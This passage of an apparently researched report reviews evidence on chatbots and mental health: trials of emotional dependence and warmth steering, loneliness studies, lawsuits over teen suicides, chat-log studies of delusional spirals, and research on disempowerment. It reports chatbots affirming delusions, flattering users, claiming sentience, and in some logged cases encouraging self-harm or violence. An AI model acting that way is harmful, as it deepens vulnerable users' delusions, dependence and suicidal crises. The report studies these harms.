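Phang and colleagues also analysed more than three million real conversations, without any human reading them. A language model looked for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling a user "honey". The researchers concentrated on the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice feature, adding anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on a given day.

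Even among roughly 6,000 of these heavy users, the majority almost never showed most of the signs. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide these people almost completely. OpenAI later estimated that well under 1% of its weekly users show heightened emotional attachment.

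Most heavy users' behaviour changed little over the period. A small group showed more emotional signs as time went on, and others showed fewer. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the increases came from the chatbot or from events in people's lives.

Together, the two papers show that ordinary usage records can be misleading about whether voice makes conversations more intimate. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, ChatGPT itself showed more emotional signs in text than in either voice version. Much of the difference in ordinary use probably comes from who chooses to speak aloud and what they want to talk about.

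### A trial that varied the chatbot's warmth

The OpenAI and MIT team changed ChatGPT's manner by giving it different instructions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the numbers inside a model instead. These researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot tries to form a relationship, as a drug trial varies the dose.

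A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained a "steering vector", a list of numbers that pushes these representations towards relationship-seeking behaviour. If h is the model's original list and v is the steering vector, the altered list is

h′ = h + λv

where λ is the dose. They used five doses from −1 to +1. At 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, behaved as usual. At +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and took a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its manner, as they might have done if it had merely been following instructions.

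In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomised whether they discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. About 89% finished, so dropouts are a much smaller concern than in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to four points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking models were about six points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between "liking" and "wanting", a distinction addiction researchers use for people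 who crave something they enjoy less and less.

Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. Some of it may have been ordinary regret at finishing something, since sadness also rose among people who used the cold models. On the last day, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked to a model only once, though people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

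A moderate dose of 0.5 had the largest effects, because people found the warmest model off-putting. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one with a dose of about 0.3.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell. About 23% came to want it more while liking it less. Some people would land in this category through small random changes in their answers, so the figure isn't a rate of dependence. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, one extra person fell into the category, a difference of about four percentage points. When relationship-seeking models also discussed emotional topics, there was one extra person for every 11.

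None of this had a detectable effect on wellbeing. The relationship-seeking models lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but the lift faded over the month. At the end, people's emotional health was the same with warm and cold models, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. A short trial can therefore rule out all but tiny average effects over four weeks, but a serious effect on a few vulnerable people might still not show in the average.

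People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had talked to an AI only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that it missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. The possible benefit of discussing policy with a chatbot for a month was unexpected, and the result should be replicated before anyone recommends the practice.

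In both trials, a chatbot's manner made little difference to loneliness over a month. The results on dependence differ, perhaps because Kirk and colleagues had twice as many participants and varied the chatbot's behaviour more sharply. They also asked simpler questions, and sadness that a conversation has ended is a much weaker sign of dependence than a high score on a full questionnaire.

### Whether a chatbot can relieve loneliness

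To find out whether chatbots help lonely people, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use one. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, recruited 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted daily with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be as supportive as possible. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote a diary entry, which PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes as a single sentence each evening.

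Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia news article *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam did no better than the diary, though the groups were small enough for the study to have missed a modest benefit. Even so, an untrained stranger did better than a chatbot built on research into good relationships. One possible reason is that two students who have texted for a fortnight might meet in person and become friends.

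Benefits felt straight after a conversation are easier to find. PsyPost describes short experiments in which a chatbot briefly improved people's mood, which fits the small lift Kirk and colleagues measured. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a more lasting benefit. Very lonely Chinese students who used the companion app Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than students who received standard support.

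The Chinese students were much lonelier at the start than an average group of new students, so they had more room to improve. They may also have had fewer people to text. If chatbots relieve loneliness mainly in people with few alternatives, a trial in the general population would probably miss the effect. People with few alternatives also have the most to lose if the app closes or changes.

### Studies that last a year

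Two weeks or a month may be too short for someone to drift away from friends. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. The researchers asked people about their chatbot use and loneliness more than once, so they could examine which came first.

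The reasoning behind such studies can be written as two equations:

later isolation = a × earlier isolation + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier isolation

If d is positive, lonely people tend to start using chatbots more. If b is positive, heavier users tend to become lonelier than lighter users who were equally lonely at the start. Folk and Dunn found both patterns for emotional isolation. People who felt isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and greater use predicted more isolation four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. They found no significant fall in social connection, which they regard as a more stable trait.

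This is good evidence that heavy use isn't only a result of loneliness, but it is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment. For example, a woman whose marriage is slowly breaking down might turn to a chatbot in March and feel more isolated in July because of the marriage, and her earlier loneliness score would not fully account for that. Another study of students, described in PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?*, also found that people turned to chatbots when they were lonely, but frequent social use did not necessarily lead to more loneliness over time.

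*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. These users are more likely to have a close relationship with a chatbot. The paper concludes that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts less contact with other people, which in turn predicts lower wellbeing. This would explain how chatbots could do harm even if every conversation were pleasant. But 63% of participants did not take the second survey, and correcting for this statistically requires assumptions about why they left.

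Of the 439 who returned, 108 (about a quarter) were able to stop using chatbots altogether. Some of them may have struggled to quit, and others may have lost interest.

| Study | Participants | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Random: voice or text, and kind of conversation | No significant effects, but heavier users fared worse |
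| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | 4 weeks | Random: warmth, topic and memory | More attachment with warm models, no gain in wellbeing |
| Li and colleagues | 296 new students | 2 weeks | Random: chatbot, student or diary | Less loneliness only after texting a student |
| Folk and Dunn | Adults in four countries | 12 months | Repeated surveys | Isolation and chatbot use each predicted the other |
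| *Living with AI Companions* | 439 Character.AI users | About a year | Two surveys | Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing |

The randomized experiments are short and found no harm to wellbeing from warmer chatbots. The worrying results come from longer studies in which people chose how much to use chatbots. Harm may take longer than a month to develop, or the wellbeing of people who keep using a companion for a year might have declined anyway. A year-long randomized experiment could distinguish between these explanations, but it would be expensive, and it would be hard to justify assigning lonely people to use something that researchers suspect makes people lonelier.

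### Whether it is attachment or addiction

Researchers also disagree about what to call the behaviour. A critical review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026, concluded that the studies do not establish true attachment to chatbots or a distinct addiction. This conclusion does not rule out that some users are suffering.

In psychology, attachment means more than fondness. According to attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain the bond between young children and their carers, people seek out an attachment figure when they are distressed. They feel safer exploring the world because that figure is there, they protest when separated, and they cannot easily replace the figure. To show attachment to a chatbot, researchers would need evidence of all four in the same people. Sadness at the end of a conversation is only partial evidence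 of protest at separation, and people can also be sad when a television series ends. The grief of some GPT-4o users suggests that they could not easily replace the model, but it doesn't show that the model had made them feel more secure.

The nearest official comparison for chatbot addiction is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognises. A person with the disorder has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite harm. The gaming must seriously impair family life, work or another important part of life, normally for at least a year. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night but still enjoys her job and sees her friends would not meet an equivalent definition for chatbot use.

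To show that chatbot addiction is distinct, researchers would also have to separate it from depression, loneliness and compulsive use of the internet in general. Someone who moves between video games and chatbots may have one problem that takes different forms. Questionnaires can't easily settle this, because many people would agree that they miss their best friend and look forward to talking to her, and the same answers about a chatbot might count towards a diagnosis.

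Researchers who speak of dependence can reasonably reply that people can need help before a condition has an agreed name. Calling ordinary enthusiasm an illness and ignoring someone who has stopped sleeping both do harm. Kirk and colleagues do not claim to have found an addiction. They point out that a higher dose usually strengthens addiction, whereas their warmest model put people off. They suggest that chatbots may do harm mainly by displacing healthier activities, but warn that vulnerable people could be affected more seriously.

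In this report, emotional dependence means distress when the chatbot is unavailable or the displacement of other people, whether or not the user is truly attached or addicted. The longer studies offer some evidence of displacement, but nobody yet knows how common either problem is. For a developer deciding whether to make a chatbot warmer, how common these problems are matters more than whether they are called attachment or addiction.

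### How users describe it

The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that researchers there examined 334 Reddit posts whose writers said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction. In the model that addiction researchers commonly use, these are preoccupation, using the activity to change one's mood, needing more of it over time, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse.

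Users wrote that they could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, and had trouble at work or in their studies. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* adds that many put the chatbot ahead of other activities. One user wondered "why humanity refused me the kindness that a robot was offering me". Some users were absorbed in role play and fantasy worlds, while others treated the chatbot as a close friend or partner. A third group could not stop asking it questions, which has little to do with companionship.

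Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about chatbot addiction and the other about the dangers of AI. They used language models to assign posts a main theme. The main theme was addiction, dependence and displaced relationships in 176 posts, and relapse, recovery and support in another 153. Their percentages imply a total of about 1,185 posts, roughly half the number collected.

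The posts are often ambivalent. Zhu and colleagues describe a user who found deep conversations with an AI character comforting but asked whether chatbots "make things worse over time". Another user had relied on AI for about a year while socially isolated, until a disgusting reply from the bot left them feeling so guilty and ashamed that it seemed a possible turning point. A survey that asked only whether people found their chatbot helpful could easily have missed both stories.

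Posts like these are good evidence that some people experience their chatbot use as a serious problem, and they suggest what researchers should ask about. They can't show how many people have the problem. The British Columbia team selected posts that already mentioned addiction, so we would expect the writers to describe symptoms of it. A post also can't establish that a chatbot caused someone's isolation, because the only evidence is the writer's own account, and the writer may not know the cause.

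The forums also leave out people whose experience was uneventful. Someone who happily talks to an AI character for half an hour before bed has little reason to join a forum about addiction, and neither does someone who got bored and deleted the app. Researchers could reach both by asking a random sample of chatbot users whether they share the forum users' complaints, then checking a year later who still has them.

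## Delusions and suicidal crises in long conversations

The randomised trials of emotional dependence lasted a month at most and involved a few thousand people, so they provide little evidence about rare crises. Evidence about users who became delusional or suicidal comes mainly from lawsuits, chat logs shared by users or their families, and OpenAI's counts. In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it.

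### Two families' lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts, according to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Strict liability can make a company responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless.

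The parents' lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), allege that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, affirmed his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The parents also allege that it gave him practical help. They argue, as Bowen Wan's parents later did, that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

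OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its first formal answer, in November 2025, it blamed Adam's "misuse" of the chatbot and listed terms of service he had allegedly broken, including a ban on use by under-18s without a parent's consent (Amin, 2025, *ChatGPT Accused Of Acting As A ‘Suicide Coach’ In Multiple Lawsuits*). OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, that people he turned to had ignored him, and that a higher dose of a medicine had worsened his depression (Thubron). It says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

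The parents accept that the chatbot repeatedly gave their son helpline details, but say he was able to get past its warnings. Both sides could be right about the messages they cite. A few very bad replies would still matter among a hundred good ones, though they wouldn't show what the rest were like. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's selection. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objects that OpenAI is blaming a boy for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to work.

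Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that October. For nearly three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for things like homework and hiking routes, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In January he decided to read the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult.

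Mathias's parents allege that over the next three months the chatbot steered him towards nihilism and presented death in a harmful way, even though it had information that he was 15. His father told KQED that the chatbot had made Mathias believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026). On 30 March, at about two in the morning, Mathias asked the chatbot directly about ending his life. His parents say that OpenAI did not alert them or the authorities in the next 23 days.

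Tech Justice Law (2026), one of two organisations representing the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. The family says investigators named the philosophical conversations as a contributing factor. Both accounts of the police findings come from the claimants' side, and people close to a teenager can easily miss his distress.

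OpenAI's general position is clearer from its response to other cases. When the mother of Alice Carrier, a Canadian web developer, sued in June 2026, a spokesperson said the conversations had taken place on an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available (Hamit, 2026, *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*). OpenAI also said that it trains its models to direct people who express an intention to harm themselves to real-world support. OpenAI would find it harder to point to an older version in the Habib case. It had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so Mathias was almost certainly using a newer model by late March.

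### Where the cases stand

Both lawsuits were still pending on 1 December 2026. In February, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, which lets one judge handle the questions they share, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine suit. Judge Ethan Schulman is now handling the proceeding, and in August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the litigation for the families, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

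By December there were 33 coordinated suits, including Habib, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would free it from strict product liability. The families reply that they object to design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate. Even if they win this argument, they will have to prove that the design contributed to each death.

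Several other suits are about delusions. Tech Justice Law filed two alongside the Habib case, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are now recovering. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and himself in August 2025, and the families allege that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that his estate's suit could continue alongside a separate suit for his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had reinforced his delusions.

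### How a user and a chatbot might reinforce a belief

*Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. Their account, published in *Nature Mental Health*, describes a loop:

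1. A user voices a belief, for example that colleagues are plotting against him.
2. The chatbot affirms it, partly because training rewards agreement.
3. The belief and the affirmation become part of the context, the text from which the model produces its next reply, so later replies lean the same way.
4. The user takes the agreement for an outside opinion and becomes surer.
5. He comes back with a stronger version of the belief, and perhaps spends less time with people who would question it.

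An example shows how much the fourth step matters. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that his colleagues are plotting against him. He asks a friend who is twice as likely to agree with him if there is a plot as if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the friend's agreement doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. If he instead asks a chatbot and treats each agreeable reply as agreement from a new friend like this, five replies raise his estimate from 5% to 63%, and ten raise it to 98%.

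A chatbot that agrees whether or not there is a plot provides no evidence of one, so he should still put the probability at 5%. He could mistakenly raise it without being ill, just by overlooking that the chatbot would have agreed anyway. Many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described a flattering chatbot as fair or honest.

Researchers have seen the second step many times in tests of commercial models. For the third step, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is fair evidence that a model adapts to what a paranoid user writes, but no human took part, and some of the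 chatbots were instructed to reinforce paranoia.

The evidence for the fourth step comes from healthier people with milder beliefs. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot ended up surer that they were right than those whose chatbot disapproved. No experiment has shown the same effect for delusions, and trying to make someone delusional would be unethical. For the fifth step, a year-long study by Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use and emotional isolation each predicted the other, but it did not cover delusions.

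The complete loop, ending in psychiatric illness, is therefore still a conjecture. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that much of their proposal is speculative and that they don't know how common the loop is. Two of them, who work in British mental health clinics, have seen patients whose psychosis or mania seemed to fit it. The group also cites a finding that doesn't quite fit their emphasis on emotional relationships. In a test of general knowledge, people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. A user might therefore enter the loop because they respect the chatbot's knowledge, without feeling close to it.

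### Chat logs from 19 people

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed real cases. Their data, which Ifländer and colleagues cite, consisted of 391,562 user and chatbot messages from 4,761 conversations involving 19 people.

Some of the 19 people answered a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusions, so the study can't show how common delusions are, even among people who report harm.

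The team drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might write, such as a claim that the chatbot is conscious. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, applied them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, it matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.61 on a related measure. For one code, whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the model's kappa was 0.08, so any result based on that code is unreliable.

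Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance in 37.5% of its messages, and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. Moore and colleagues classed more than 70% of chatbot messages as sycophantic in one passage and more than 80% in another. This category includes summarising what the user has just said, which made up 36.3% of chatbot messages. Counsellors are trained to do this too, so the remarks about great significance are stronger evidence of flattery than the overall sycophancy figure.

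When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people may have become romantic in conversations that already absorbed them.

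Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9% (about seven messages). After 82 messages about violence towards others, it encouraged the user in 33.3% of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. The paper's text also gives 17% for encouragement, probably because someone confused the two figures. Either way, the numbers are small, and one or two people may have written many of the messages.

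When the team could identify the model used in a chat, it was usually GPT-4o, though GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages. One of the 19 people died by suicide. Others had delusions for weeks, which badly damaged their careers and relationships.

These logs are good evidence that chatbots affirmed delusions over long periods, but they include no comparison group. Moore and colleagues could apply the same codes to the logs of equally heavy users who came to no harm and look for differences, such as in how the chatbot responded when a user expressed doubt.

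### Why risk may build gradually

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) applies the argument about multi-turn harm to mental health crises. A user may sleep less, withdraw from other people and think about little except the chatbot, even though no single message breaks a rule. Testing only for dangerous replies would catch the harm too late, like warning patients about alcohol only once they are visibly jaundiced.

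Long conversations could be more dangerous for two reasons, and they call for different tests. One is simply that there are more replies. If each reply has a small probability p of being seriously harmful, and failures are independent, the probability of at least one among n replies is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 1% over ten replies and 63% over a thousand. Adam Raine exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. If the chance per reply never changed, a developer could estimate it from thousands of short tests and calculate the risk in longer conversations.

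The other possibility is that p itself rises as the conversation goes on, which Morrin calls drift. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, and it found this in one version of GPT-5 using 40-turn tests. Morrin also cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in one. Many tests stop at about five turns, which is too early to show how far this goes, because harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

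Even a test of one very long conversation might miss what happened to the people in the chat logs. Half of their conversations had no more than 14 messages, but they averaged about 250 conversations each. Mathias Habib's parents likewise describe a change over three months of separate sessions. Testers may need to follow a person's whole history with a chatbot, particularly if it remembers earlier chats.

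They would also need to follow the person, because, as Morrin points out, nobody can reliably read a mental state from a transcript. Two people can write similar things while one is calm and the other highly agitated, and the psychiatric patients at greatest risk are sometimes those who say least. Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and later to ask how they slept.

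The Habib family complains that ChatGPT didn't end the conversation when Mathias raised suicide. Morrin is wary of abrupt endings, because patients whose therapy stops prematurely tend to do worse, and unplanned disconnections can interrupt the help people get from crisis lines. These findings are a reason to test the effects of ending chatbot conversations before making it a rule, though they don't show that it is harmful.

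### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published three estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious difficulty in a given week:

- About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
- About 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Hindustan Times reports a calculation that puts the suicide figure at more than 1.35 million people a week, assuming 900 million users. With 1.2 billion users, the 0.07% with signs of psychosis or mania would be 840,000 people. The same person can appear in more than one group, so the figures can't simply be added. The low percentages also help explain why trials miss such crises. A trial of 2,028 people, like the one by Kirk and colleagues, would on average include one or two with signs of psychosis or mania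 in a given week.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harms. The 0.15% includes both people who arrive in despair and leave having called a friend and people whom the chatbot made worse. Many of these people would have been in the same state that week without a chatbot. The figures are also based on signs in users' messages rather than diagnoses, and someone who is ill for a month may be counted in four separate weeks.

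The figures are also not an upper limit on harm, because they leave out anyone whose messages look normal. For example, a woman who has stopped sleeping because of her chatbot conversations about physics may never write anything that a detector would flag as mania.

Finding rare cases automatically is also harder than it sounds. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

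| | Signs present | Signs absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 alarms, about 39%, are correct. The detector rarely flags a healthy user, but healthy users outnumber those with signs by more than 1,400 to one. Detecting all 700 users with signs would raise the share of correct alarms only to 41%. Reducing false alarms to 0.01% of healthy users would raise it to 86%.

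If OpenAI simply counted alarms from this detector, it would report 0.16%, more than twice the true share. False alarms were a problem in practice in the chat log study, where Moore and colleagues checked the 133 messages that their model had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

Whether 39% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does very little harm. Sending the police to the wrong house could frighten a family, and people who heard about it might stop telling a chatbot, or anyone, how they feel. The Habibs think OpenAI should have warned them, and the harm from a mistaken warning of that kind would fall somewhere between the two.

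### Whether chatbots cause the crises

In October 2026, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) reported on research that linked extensive chatbot use with severe psychological outcomes. The headline said that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, which is a stronger claim than a link. Such a link has at least three other possible explanations, and each may be right about some users.

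Some users were ill before they talked to a chatbot. OpenAI argues that this was true of Adam Raine, and Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a Californian man with bipolar disorder says in his own suit that he shared existing delusions with ChatGPT. But a chatbot can make an existing illness worse, as he alleges ChatGPT did. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis to be at particular risk because they tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. Prior illness would make it harder to work out how much the chatbot contributed, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot contributed nothing.

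Coincidence must also account for some cases. The World Health Organization's figures imply that roughly nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, that rate would mean about 108,000 suicides a year, or some 2,000 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. This estimate is rough because users differ from the world's population in age and country. Still, some of those people would have talked to ChatGPT in their last weeks, and a few would have left transcripts that look terrible in hindsight.

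Coincidence explains why many people who die have used ChatGPT, but not what ChatGPT wrote to them. If the Raines are right that it discouraged their son from confiding in his family, that reply was dangerous regardless of how many users would have died by suicide anyway. The number of lawsuits is weak evidence either way. Thirty-three is small compared with 108,000 deaths, but most families probably never read the conversations, and many who did would not sue.

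People in crisis may also seek out chatbots, in which case ChatGPT's heaviest emotional users would have more crises than average even if it helped most of them. Hospitals likewise have many deaths mainly because ill people go to them.

This explanation applies less well to Mathias Habib, at least as his parents describe him, because he came to the chatbot with a question about a book. It also can't account for the order of events in some of the chat logs. One of the 19 people began by using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a conscious version of a character. The conversation clearly shaped the content of that belief, but it is harder to know whether the person would otherwise have developed a different delusion.

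Chatbots have probably worsened some people's crises, because in transcripts they affirm users' delusions, and in experiments affirmation makes people more certain of their beliefs. The evidence doesn't show how often this happens, or whether chatbots prevent more crises than they worsen. Some users report that a chatbot reduced their suicidal thoughts, but court records are likely to miss such cases because the families have no reason to sue.

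A court can decide whether a chatbot harmed one person without knowing its overall effect on users. In California, a family generally has to show that a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, not the only one. A developer deciding how to change a chatbot used by a billion people needs to know the overall effect, which 33 verdicts would not show.

Morrin suggests collecting clinicians' reports of suspected cases, asking patients to donate their transcripts, and linking these to health records with their consent. Existing clinical notes can also help a little. A review of psychiatric case notes cited by Moore and colleagues found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. For comparison, researchers also need to know how many similar patients used chatbots and got better, which is harder to find out.

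OpenAI could begin with its own records, which show when each user's model changed. If signs of psychosis fell after February 2026 among people who had used GPT-4o until then, but not among people who had already moved to newer models, GPT-4o would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to follow both groups for several months, because people grieving for GPT-4o might well have got worse before they got better.

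## Handing judgement and skills to an assistant

Most people who rely on a chatbot never come near a crisis, but they may still give up judgement or skills they would rather have kept. A woman might let a chatbot decide whether her friend has treated her badly, and a trainee might let it do the work that would have taught him his trade. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases of people giving up their own judgement. Other researchers have run experiments on whether people who get help from AI lose skills or fail to learn them.

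### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They take a person's circumstances as given, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values counts as empowered.

They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade her that the forest is only degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there. It might leave her with the right facts but press her into ranking economic needs above nature, although she cares more about nature. Or it might change neither her facts nor her values, but because she is short of time, she might ask it to write her public comment and send something that doesn't reflect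 her position.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment:

- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user delegates moral judgements to the chatbot.
- Action distortion potential means that the user delegates decisions or actions that depend on her values.

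Doctors have this kind of potential over their patients because they control the prescriptions and explain the illness, though most use it well. Similarly, if a woman asks Claude whether her partner is abusive and Claude says yes, the conversation may score highly for this potential even if Claude is right.

### How a model sorted the conversations

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool in which language models, rather than researchers, read and summarise conversations. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion potential, for example, failing to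 correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild and confirming a delusion as severe.

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's. This is a lenient test, because a model that answered "mild" every time would be within one step of every human rating except "severe". The first filter removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Since one Claude model was judging the replies of others, it may have shared some of their blind spots. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

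The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

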